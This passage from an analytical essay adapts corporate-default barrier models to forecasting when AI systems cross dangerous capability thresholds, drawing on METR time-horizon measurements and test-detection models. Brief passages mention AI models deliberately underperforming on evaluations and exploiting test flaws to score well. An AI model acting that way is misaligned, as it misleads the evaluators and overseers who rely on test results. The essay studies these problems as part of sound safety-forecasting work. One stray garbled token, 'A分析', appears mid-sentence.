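The average crossing time rises only from 12.9 to 13.2 months, but the standard deviation of crossing times roughly triples, from 2.2 to 6.5 months. About 88% of the variance now comes from uncertainty about the distance, and the rest from random fluctuations in progress. In this example, measuring the distance better would improve the forecast far more than modeling the fluctuations better.

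A planner who looks ahead one quarter at a time now sees the risk rise steadily instead of jumping at the end of the year, and it is high enough to justify some preparation from the start.

These figures assume that a reliable test has just ruled out a crossing. If observers had been watching continuously, distances close to zero would have almost no probability, but this lowers the results by less than 0.2 percentage points. The results change more if nobody could have noticed a crossing. The normal distribution for the distance then keeps its part below zero, which gives a 2.3% chance that the threshold has already been crossed. The probability of having crossed it rises to 7% after three months, 46% after a year and 78% after eighteen months. About a third of the three-month figure thus comes from the chance that an undetected crossing has already happened, in which case preparations that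 start today would be too late.

### When uncertainty lowers the risk

Uncertainty about the distance raised the three-month risk in the example from practically zero to 5%, but it lowered the eighteen-month risk from 98% to 77%. In three months, the drift covers only 0.7 doublings, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the distance is unusually short. In eighteen months, the drift covers 4.2 doublings, which is more than enough if the distance is three. But the distance might be five or six, in which case a crossing by then is unlikely.

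More generally, the probability of a crossing by a given date falls along an S-shaped curve as the distance increases. It is close to one when the distance is much less than the drift covers by that date, and close to zero when the distance is much greater. Averaging over a range of distances lowers the probability where it is high and raises it where it is low, so symmetrical uncertainty about the distance pulls the forecast towards 50%.

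When the threshold is close, uncertainty about the distance can reduce even the near-term risk. A system known to be half a doubling from the threshold has an 85% chance of crossing it within three months. If that estimate has a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, the chance falls to 75%. A developer that appears to be almost at a threshold therefore cannot assume that poor measurements make its safety margin smaller.

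For most firms, the curve has no such high part. Duffie and Lando show that when a firm's assets do not tend to fall, noisy accounts that are right on average always raise the yield investors should demand. They add that there are exceptions when assets drift towards the barrier. AI capabilities normally drift towards the threshold, so less transparency means more risk only for dates by which a crossing is still fairly unlikely.

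There is also a limit to how far uncertainty can raise the initial risk. As a normal distribution with a mean of three doublings widens, its density at the threshold grows until the standard deviation is also three doublings. If it widens further, the density there falls because the probability is spread too thinly.

### What a quiet year reveals

Suppose a year passes without a crossing, and the analyst is confident that one would have been noticed. The shorter starting distances are now unlikely, because most systems that started there would have crossed. The average estimate of the starting distance rises from about 3.1 doublings to just over 4. The estimate of progress during the year falls from 2.8 doublings to 2.7. On average, about 1.4 doublings remain.

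If the starting distance were known to be three doublings, the average remaining distance would be 0.5 doublings. The analyst who is uncertain about the distance therefore estimates a 32% chance of a crossing in the next three months, compared with 74% under the known-distance model. Aalen and Gjessing describe the same selection effect in medicine, where the frailest patients tend to die first, so the risk in the surviving group can fall even while each patient's risk is rising.

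In the AI example, the hazard still rises after a year in which no system reaches the dangerous level, because progress brings systems closer to that level even if the distance is long. The hazard rises more slowly than it would if the distance were known.

A lack of news is weaker evidence that no crossing has happened if crossings can go unnoticed. The prior chance of a crossing during the year was 45%. If the analyst had only a 50% chance of noticing a crossing, then after a year without news there is still a 29% chance that one happened. If the analyst had no way of noticing a crossing, the figure would stay at 45%. Before lowering a forecast because nothing has happened, an analyst should therefore estimate how likely it is that a crossing would have been noticed.

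### Why the shape of the belief matters

The risk over the next three months depends on the shape of the distribution of the distance as well as its mean and standard deviation. A lognormal distribution with the same mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1.5 gives very little probability to distances close to zero, so the chance of a crossing within three months is just under 1% instead of 5%. The chance within a year is 54% instead of 45%.

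Aalen and Gjessing give a family of starting distributions whose effect on the hazard can be calculated exactly. With volatility set to 1, the density of the distance is proportional to x^k · exp(−μx), so a higher k means less probability near the barrier. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger, and falls if k is smaller. When k is 0, the density is highest at the barrier, and the probability of an early crossing grows with the square root of time, as it does just after a clear test.

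In *Randomized First Passage Times*, Jaimungal, Kreinin and Valov (2009) choose a distribution of crossing times and ask which distribution of starting distances would produce it. For a barrier that approaches at a steady speed and crossing times that follow a gamma distribution, they prove that exactly one distribution of starting distances does so, provided the long-run hazard is no higher than μ²/(2σ²), the limit for a known distance.

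Their result covers the constant hazard of 0.93 a year contrasted earlier with the barrier model. A barrier model with the drift and volatility of the AI example gives exactly the same forecast if the starting distance has a mean of three doublings and a distribution that is exponential except within about 0.05 doublings of the threshold, where it thins out. The chance of a crossing within three months is then 21%. An average distance of three doublings can therefore give a three-month risk of practically zero, 1%, 5% or 21%, depending on how probability is spread around that average.

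This flexibility makes the model hard to test on crossing dates alone, because a forecaster who may choose any starting distribution can fit very different records equally well. Letting the barrier move adds more freedom. In *Killed Brownian Motion with a Prescribed Lifetime Distribution and Models of Default*, Ettinger, Evans and Hening (2014) fix the starting distribution and use a soft barrier, beyond which default happens at a limited rate. They prove that moving this barrier over time can reproduce any sufficiently smooth survival curve whose hazard stays below that rate.

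The starting distribution therefore has to come from direct evidence about capability and the threshold. For a three-month forecast, the analyst mainly needs to judge the probability that the threshold is less than 0.7 doublings away. In the running example, where the best system has a time horizon of 12 hours, that means a threshold below about 20 hours.

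## What corporate defaults show about these models

Barrier models were built to model default, so the record of real defaults is the best available evidence on the method. The models reproduce observed default rates over five or ten years well but predict far too few defaults in the first year or two. Ranking firms by their distance to default is a good way to identify those most at risk, even where the probabilities calculated from that distance are badly wrong.

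### Default rates over one year and over ten

Katz and Shokhirev fitted the plain first-passage model to Standard and Poor's record of corporate defaults from 1981 to 2008. They left out the safest firms because only five companies first rated AAA, the top rating, had defaulted in that period. They used 431 defaulters first rated BB and 897 first rated B, the weaker rating. For each rating, they searched for the starting distance and drift that best reproduced the share of firms in default after each of the first twenty years.

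The best-fitting starting distances from the barrier were 2.86 standard deviations of a year's asset growth for BB firms and 2.07 for B firms. The drift away from the barrier was nearly the same for both, so the starting distance explains most of the difference between their default rates. The table gives the percentage of firms in default, rounded to one decimal place. The "survivable" columns are for a variant of the model, explained below.

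| Years since first rating | BB, observed | BB, plain | BB, survivable | B, observed | B, plain | B, survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 35.8 |

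From the third year on, the plain model's default rates are almost always within one percentage point of the actual rates. In the first year, its rate is about a fifth of the actual rate for BB-rated companies and half for B-rated ones. The long-run fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Katz and Shokhirev chose the distance and drift to match the same defaults, and a smooth rising curve is easy to match with two adjustable numbers.

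A harder test takes the inputs from another source. *Predictions of Default Probabilities in Structural Models of Debt* (Leland, 2004) compared several barrier models' predictions with Moody's default data for 1970 to 2000. The models fitted the data very well over periods of five years or longer, for both strong and weak ratings, but tended to predict too few defaults over shorter periods.

A later lecture, Leland's *On Structural Models of Debt* (2007), reports that 0.14% of firms rated Baa default within one year and 4.56% within ten. Leland took the firms' asset volatility, 22% a year, from separate research instead of choosing it to match the default rates. Over periods longer than seven years, the actual default rate lay between the model's results for volatilities of 21.5% and 22.5%. Over periods of up to four years, the model predicted less than half of the actual defaults. Tarashev's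 *An Empirical Evaluation of Structural Credit Risk Models* (2005) also found that models with a fixed barrier tend to predict too few defaults.

The plain model predicts too few early defaults, as theory leads one to expect when an analyst treats the distance as known and the movement as smooth. There are at least three ways to correct this. Leland adds rare, sudden losses to the model. Katz and Shokhirev change what happens at the barrier. A分析 third is to allow for differences between firms with the same rating, which may be at quite different distances. If the distances of BB firms were spread around 2.86 with a standard deviation of 0.65, the plain model's first-year default rate would rise from 0.21% to about 1%, the observed rate. The five-year rate would also rise, from 9% to 11%, so the average distance and the drift would need refitting.

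Each of these changes can correct the model's first-year default predictions, so default rates alone are not enough to tell which is right. The difference matters for AI forecasting because better tests can reduce the risk from not knowing how close a system is to the threshold, but not the risk of a sudden jump in capability.

The fits also come from a setting where chance matters much more than drift. In a year, a typical BB firm drifts 0.24 standard deviations away from its barrier, so it defaults only after a run of bad luck. In the running AI example, capability drifts 5.6 standard deviations towards the threshold in a year. Corporate defaults therefore mostly test the random part of the formula, while the AI forecast depends mostly on the drift. A model could predict the timing of defaults perfectly and still be wrong about AI if progress sped up or slowed down.

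### A barrier that a firm can survive

Real firms whose assets have fallen to the barrier often renegotiate their debts or get help from a government. Katz and Shokhirev's variant softens the barrier, so that firms reaching it default only at a limited rate. The flow of firms into default is k times the density of firms at the barrier, where k measures how readily they fail. Firms that don't fail move back up. An infinite k gives the plain model, and if k is zero, no firm ever defaults.

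With this change, the best starting distances fall to 1.72 for BB and 1.09 for B. If some firms survive reaching the barrier, more firms have to reach it to produce the same number of defaults, so they must start closer. Firms that start closer also default earlier, which is why the first-year figures improve so much. But the variant has one more adjustable number than the plain model, which would improve almost any fit.

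The chance that a firm ever defaults once it has reached the barrier is k/(k + a), where a is the drift away from the barrier. With the fitted values, B firms that have reached the barrier have a 64% chance of ever defaulting and a 28% chance of defaulting within a year.

The distinction between reaching the barrier and suffering the loss is useful for AI. After a system crosses a capability threshold, harm follows only if the safeguards fail and either someone misuses the system or it acts harmfully by itself. A forecast of harm therefore needs both a crossing date and a rate at which harm follows. Suppose, for illustration, that this rate is 10% a year. In the running example with a known distance, the chance of a crossing within eighteen months is 98%, but the chance of harm in that period would be only about 4%, since most crossings would come late. There would be a 90% chance of no harm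 in the year after a crossing, so a lack of harm is poor evidence that no crossing has happened.

Default data cannot be used to estimate the rate for AI, and the variant must be adapted before it is applied to AI. A firm that reaches the barrier and survives tends to move away from it as its assets grow, whereas an AI developer's systems keep improving after they cross the threshold, so the danger may keep growing unless safeguards improve too.

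Katz (2011), in a sequel on position-dependent killing, lets default happen anywhere in a zone near the barrier. That version fits firms rated A or BBB very well but weaker firms poorly, whereas the survivable barrier fits every rating from A to CCC. Katz also cites data on companies that kept operating with debts of more than twice their assets, and others that filed for bankruptcy while their assets still exceeded their debts. A capability threshold is probably no more exact, since a system somewhat below it might contribute to serious harm and one above it might do none.

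### Picking out the riskiest firms

A lender choosing between borrowers needs to know which are most likely to default. The usual measure is the *distance to default*, which is roughly how many standard deviations of asset growth separate a firm's assets from its debts. Nobody can observe the market value of all a firm's assets, so analysts infer it from the share price. Merton's model treats a share as an option on the assets, because shareholders get whatever is left after the debts are paid and don't owe the shortfall if the assets are worth less than the debts. The analyst guesses the volatility of the assets, uses it to work out their value on each day of the past year from that day's share price, calculates a new volatility from those values, and repeats until the volatility stops changing.

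Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, tested whether the full Merton calculation is worth the effort by comparing it with a naive version. The naive version adds the market value of the shares to the face value of the debt and estimates volatility with a simple weighted average. Their data covered American firms from 1980 to 2003, with 1,449 defaults. Each quarter, they sorted the firms into ten equal groups by estimated risk and counted how many of the defaulting firms had been in the riskiest group. The full calculation put 64.9% of them in that group and the naive version put 65.8% there, compared with 10% for a random ordering.

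For 1991 to 2003, adding firm size, debt, stock volatility, recent returns and profits raised the share in the riskiest group from 68.8% to 77.1%. When Bharath and Shumway then dropped the full Merton calculation and kept the naive one, the share was 76.8%. The published version, Bharath and Shumway (2008), *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, concludes that the distance has a useful form but does not contain all the information needed to forecast default. The benefit apparently comes from comparing a firm's cushion with its volatility, and solving the equations exactly adds little.

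The barrier itself may also add little. *Predicting Default Merton vs. Leland* (Wilhelmsson and Forssbæck, 2017) studied American firms from 1980 to 2015. Merton's original model, in which a firm can default only on the date its debt falls due, predicted bankruptcies far better than Leland's barrier model on data not used for fitting. This weakens the case that a more realistic account of the event will produce better forecasts.

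Duffie, Saita and Wang (2007), in *Multi-period corporate default prediction with stochastic covariates*, use distance to default without a barrier. In their model, a firm can default at any time, at a hazard that depends on this distance, its share return over the past year, the return on the American stock market and the short-term interest rate. They estimated the model from 392,404 monthly observations of 2,770 American industrial firms between 1980 and 2004, with 497 defaults.

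Distance to default mattered far more than the other variables. Each additional standard deviation cuts the estimated hazard by about two thirds. At the start of 2001, after its shares had fallen 71% in a year, Xerox was 0.95 standard deviations from default. By the start of 2004 it was 3.7 standard deviations away, a change that alone would lower its hazard by about 95%.

To test the model on new cases, Duffie and colleagues estimated it from data up to the end of 1992 and ranked firms by risk in each later year. The riskiest fifth included about 92% of the firms that defaulted within a year. The model's accuracy ratio, which is about 0 for a random ranking and close to 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.87 for defaults within one year and 0.70 for defaults within five. Moody's credit ratings had a one-year ratio of 0.65 between 1999 and 2003.

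The same variables did not predict mergers, because distance to default has little to do with whether another company buys the firm. The accuracy ratio was −0.03, even though the data contained 872 mergers, far more than the number of defaults. An AI forecast could fail in the same way if it measures distance on software tasks when the threshold concerns biology, even if the measurement is accurate.

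### From a ranking to a probability

All these tests measure only how well a model ranks firms by default risk. If an analyst doubled every firm's probability of default, the ranking and the accuracy ratio would stay the same. Getting the probabilities themselves right is called *calibration*. *Discriminatory Power and Predictions of Defaults of Structural Credit Risk Models* (Wong, Hui and Lo, 2009) assesses ranking and calibration separately for 2,050 companies in 46 economies.

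In Merton's model, a firm whose distance to default is D has a probability Φ(−D) of defaulting within a year. This can differ widely from the hazard given by Duffie and colleagues' published coefficients. The table compares the two for firms at the same distance, assuming flat share prices and a short-term interest rate of 4%.

| Distance to default | Merton's formula, chance within a year | Hazard estimated from real defaults, per year |
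|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Both columns rank the firms in the same order, but the formula gives more than six times the estimated risk for the weakest firm and about a thousandth of it for the strongest. The comparison is approximate because a firm's distance changes during the year, but that cannot explain gaps this large.

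According to Bharath and Shumway, Moody's KMV allows for the problem by using historical data, instead of the normal distribution, to turn distances to default into probabilities. An analyst can look up how often firms at a distance of 4 have defaulted in the past and use that frequency. The theory is then needed only to rank firms by risk, since the probabilities come from the record of defaults.

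An AI forecaster has no such record to look up. A ranking could help a regulator decide which developer to inspect first, but deciding when safeguards must be ready requires a probability for a given date. In the running example, that probability comes straight from the formula. The second table column shows how misleading a very small probability can be, such as the practically zero risk for the first three months when the distance is known.

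A model that predicts the average default rate well can still be wrong in a particular year. Duffie and colleagues' model implied about 471 defaults over the period, close to the actual 497, though this compares the model with the data used to fit it. They also report that it underestimates how strongly defaults cluster. Katz gives an example from the financial crisis, when the share of rated companies that defaulted rose from 0.36% in 2007 to 3.99% in 2009. A forecaster with data from only calm years could not have learned about such a rise.

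Duffie and colleagues found that a firm's distance to default tends to return to a target level, about 3.1 for the median firm, as companies pay out money when their debts are light and retain it when they are heavy. Feldhütter and Schaefer point out that most barrier models nevertheless hold a firm's debt constant, and find that allowing it to change improves predictions of credit spreads. A developer competing to build the most capable system has little such reason to stay at a fixed distance from a dangerous capability, so this stabilising tendency is another part of the corporate record that may not apply to AI.

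### Do less transparent firms pay more?

Duffie and Lando's theory of noisy reports implies that investors should demand higher credit spreads (extra yield over safe bonds) from firms with unreliable accounts, above all on short-term debt. Yu (2005), in *Accounting transparency and the term structure of credit spreads*, tested this with American corporate bonds from the 1990s. Yu measured transparency using a ranking of firms' disclosure by the Association for Investment Management and Research, a professional body of financial analysts. Firms with better rankings tended to have lower spreads, and the difference was especially large for short-term bonds.

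*Accounting Transparency and the Term Structure of Credit Default Swap Spreads* repeats the test with credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default. At a maturity of one year, insuring the debt of less transparent firms cost 0.2 percentage points more, or $2,000 more a year for each $1 million of debt. The difference was not significant at long maturities. The effect was largest for the riskiest firms, which is consistent with the idea that noise matters most when the barrier might be close.

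These results concern prices, so they show how investors judge the risk and are only indirect evidence of whether those judgments are right. Hu and Zhao (2023) provide some evidence on the risk itself, finding that firms with more complete accounts are less likely to default. Duffie and Lando's theory would suggest this, but firms in trouble may also publish less, so the incomplete accounts could be a result of the risk.

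Investors face the same ambiguity when a firm discloses little, since it may have poor accounts or be hiding bad news. Random errors in the accounts widen the range of possible distances to default, while concealment suggests that the true distance is shorter than the reported one. Similarly, if an AI developer runs few tests, outsiders should be less certain about its distance from dangerous capability levels. If it runs many but publishes only the reassuring results, they should also lower their best estimate of that distance.

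### What made calibration possible

Credit analysts could find and correct their models' errors because they had unusually good data. AI forecasters have some of the same advantages, but in a weaker form.

| What calibration needs | Corporate default | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate cases | 2,770 firms in Duffie and colleagues' data | A handful of leading developers using similar methods |
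| Many events | 497 defaults in the same data | At most one first crossing per developer for each threshold |
| Frequent readings of the distance | Share prices every trading day | Evaluations of some new models |
| A visible event with a date | A missed payment or a bankruptcy filing | A judgement that a threshold has been crossed |
| A long record | Decades, including several recessions | Time horizons for models since 2019 |

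The shortage of events is the most serious gap. Katz and Shokhirev considered five defaults in 28 years too few to fit a model for AAA firms, and most dangerous capabilities have fewer known crossings than that. Waiting for more crossings will not help much, because a planner needs the forecast before the first one.

A share price also combines the judgements of many investors who lose money if they are wrong, and it changes within minutes of new information. An AI evaluation usually comes from one team, which may have had limited time with the model.

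AI forecasters can still test part of their method on thresholds that systems have already passed. A forecaster could fit the drift and volatility to time horizons measured up to some past date, then compare the model's predicted dates for reaching one, two and four hours with the actual dates. These crossings all lie on a single path of progress, however, so one unexpected change of speed would affect every later date. The comparison also tests only how fast capability changes, not whether a horizon of 96 hours, or any other figure, is the point at which a system becomes dangerous.

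## How well present capability can be measured

In Duffie and Lando's model, bondholders know how large the error in a firm's accounts is likely to be. Someone forecasting AI capabilities has evaluations instead of accounts, and has to estimate their error before using them. METR's time horizon is the best place to start, because METR publishes an uncertainty interval for each model along with its data and code.

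METR fits its success curve to about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. As METR explained in March 2026, the fit finds the horizon and slope that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so 16 variants of a task count as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate uncertainty, METR draws families at random, with repeats, then tasks within them and attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the middle 95% of the results as an interval. The interval therefore mainly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set.

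On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval of 6 to 98 hours. In early March it corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty on steep curves that had inflated the horizons of the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

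The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans a factor of about 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. The middle 95% of a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.9 doublings. At the running example's speed of 2.8 doublings a year, 0.9 doublings takes four months. For a planner who wants to know the risk over the next three months, the typical error in measuring present capability is therefore larger than the progress expected in that time.

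In the running example, the error in measuring present capability is about a third of the three-doubling distance to the threshold. Credit analysts have worked with larger relative errors. In Duffie and Lando's example, the error in the new report was as large as the firm's distance from the barrier.

### Where the error comes from

The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon most. METR estimates that it often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and the published interval already includes this uncertainty. The March analysis also examined three sources of error that the interval leaves out, and correcting for them mostly lowers the figure for Opus 4.6.

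One source of error in measured time horizons is the assumed shape of the success curve. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point, the model's horizon, towards longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved.

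METR tried about ten other curves, whose estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. To compare them, it left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the rest. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

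Another source of uncertainty is that about 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing these tasks changes most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of this drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and the previous model, Opus 4.5, failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of work. If so, the high scores reflect real ability, but a few tasks still add 0.7 doublings to the estimate.

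The last source of error is the human completion times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. To estimate the horizon without noise, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards.

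| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12 hours | – |
| Same slope for every model | a little over 8 hours | −0.5 |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | −0.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | −1.2 |

These differences overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the error. For example, once every model has the same slope, adjusting for noise lowers the horizon by only another 6%. The lowest figure in the table nearly equals the lower end of the published interval. METR also warns that the noise adjustment is very uncertain, and could not rule out a true effect anywhere from no change to a 60% reduction.

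METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, so a task that many people gave up on looks easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, or about half a doubling. It also found that random error in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If all the times were too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings.

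### Models that outgrow the tests

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. It is lopsided because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, little in the data shows at what task length its success rate would fall to half.

METR had already tried to fix this. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it added a note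 to the chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Sixteen hours is 0.4 doublings above the estimate for Opus 4.6, or less than two months of progress at the running example's speed. The example's threshold of 96 hours is another 2.6 doublings higher. Those tests could therefore have shown that a system was approaching the threshold, but could not have reliably shown that it had reached it.

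Whether a METR result is usable can also depend on the scoring rules. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to exploit the tests as failures, and beyond the reliable range when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the measurements include much longer tasks, and that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 1.7 doublings above the corrected estimate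 of 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

The update also covers work that a program cannot mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers and still be far from a threshold that depends on research judgement.

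### Capability that the tests miss

Errors in the fit can go either way. Three other errors mostly make the best system look weaker than it is.

The first is weak elicitation. Before its main test, METR tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The main runs limit time and the amount of text the model may produce. Someone with more time or a larger budget might get more out of the same model.

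Tests before a release can be much less extensive than this. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and ran only a few evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Such evidence may be good, but most of it comes from the developer even though the assessment is an outside one.

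Second, developers have stronger models than those they have released. On 23 September 2026, METR (2026) recorded its judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above" an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. This judgment became public on 9 November, 47 days later. At 2.8 doublings a year, capability advances by about 0.4 doublings in that time, and the full lag is longer because the model existed before METR saw it. METR has also listed some released models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as having no published horizon.

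Better access helps the evaluator more than it helps the public. METR saw far more internal information than usual for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An outside forecaster can use those conclusions but cannot check how well the evidence supports them.

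Third, a test shows only what a model managed to do. A success demonstrates an ability, provided the model did not cheat. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the instructions were unclear, a tool broke, or nobody wrote a task that would have brought the ability out. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make the test understate its ability further.

Some evidence suggests that test results overstate what models can do in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's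 internal figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of about five doublings.

Whether such a gap changes the distance to the threshold depends on how the analyst defined the threshold. If the threshold is a 96-hour horizon on METR's tasks, performance in an office does not affect the distance. If the threshold is the ability to do 96 hours of real research, the distance could be several doublings longer than METR's figure implies. Comparing a benchmark horizon with a threshold in real working hours would make the forecast date years earlier.

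### A model of tests as a lower bound

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models this third error mathematically. The model puts all dangerous capability on one scale. Testers cannot see a system's true level, y_t, but they have tests for different levels, and their estimate ŷ is the highest level at which a test detects the capability. Tests for levels above y_t never detect it, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

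How far it falls short depends on the *test sensitivity* r(y), the rate at which tests detect capability near level y. For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, every test between ŷ and the true level has to miss. The probability of this is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − ŷ)). The shortfall then follows an exponential distribution. Small shortfalls are the most likely, large ones are progressively rarer, and once the system is well above the bottom of the scale the average is 1/k. The chance that the tests have detected a crossing of a threshold y* is

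1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)).

It is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the system moves further past the threshold.

In the running example, suppose tests around the 96-hour threshold have a sensitivity of 2 per doubling, so that they understate capability by half a doubling on average. Three months after crossing the threshold, the system is about 0.7 doublings past it, and there is a 75% chance that testers have noticed. The average delay in detection is about two months. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per doubling, the chance after three months is 30% and the average delay is almost nine months. If nobody has written tests for the first doubling beyond the threshold, testers cannot detect the crossing until about four months after it happens, however good the harder tests are.

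Bova and colleagues show that the chance of detecting a threshold crossing depends heavily on how well tests work beyond the threshold. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and capability rises by 1 per period. With their less sensitive tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, that chance rises to about 40%. The average delay among detected crossings falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, because most of the crossings that would have been detected late are now never detected. A short average delay can therefore be a sign of poor tests. If the threshold lies where testing is weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, even with tests that are highly sensitive at lower levels.

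That last case resembles a 96-hour threshold with tests that are reliable only up to 16 hours, though only loosely, because METR extrapolates from a fitted curve instead of using the hardest task a model has completed. But a developer whose safety policy depends on specific tests for a dangerous ability is in much the same position as the testers in the model.

The model makes two assumptions that real tests often violate. It assumes there are no false alarms, but an AI system can pass a test without having the ability by exploiting a flaw in the test. It also assumes that misses at different levels are independent, but one badly chosen tool can make a system fail every hard task at once, so large shortfalls are probably more common than the exponential distribution implies. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate, and all the numbers in their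 examples are illustrative.

### Testing on a limited budget

Longer tasks also cost more to run. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from METR's original data that doubling the human time for a task roughly doubles the cost of running an AI system on it. The cost of an evaluation that keeps pace with capability therefore doubles each time the horizon doubles. At 2.8 doublings a year, it would rise about sevenfold annually if prices per unit of computation stayed the same.

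Bova defines a full evaluation as one whose tasks range from those a system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. These are also the most expensive, so halving the budget removes only about one doubling from the top of the range.

Bova then simulated evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030, with a threshold of about 290 hours, and compared METR's method of fitting a curve to the results with a weighted score, which adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and is closer to ordinary practice. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets it detected the crossing late, and increasingly often not at all, because a set without hard tasks limits how high the score can go. The fitted curve produced no such delay, even with large budget cuts.

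Part of this advantage comes from the simulation's design. The simulated systems succeed at exactly the rates METR's type of curve predicts, so the method always has the right formula for extrapolating to harder tasks. With Opus 4.6, however, several reasonable formulas gave quite different answers near the top of the range. Bova's result is still a good reason to record how hard each task is, since a percentage score gives no basis for extrapolating.

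### What shape the uncertainty should have

Hidden capability can only raise the true level, so a symmetric starting distribution for measured capability is wrong for it, though reasonable for errors in the fit. The simplest such distribution would be a bell curve in doublings, centred on 12 hours with a standard deviation of 0.9, which makes a true level of 6 hours as likely as one of 24.

Copying METR's lopsided interval would not solve the problem. The interval's upper end is high because METR had few long tasks, and other evidence makes a horizon of 66 hours unlikely for Opus 4.6. Cotra notes that Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 hours to 66 would take 3.7 doublings, but the running example's drift gives about 0.6 doublings in two and a half months.

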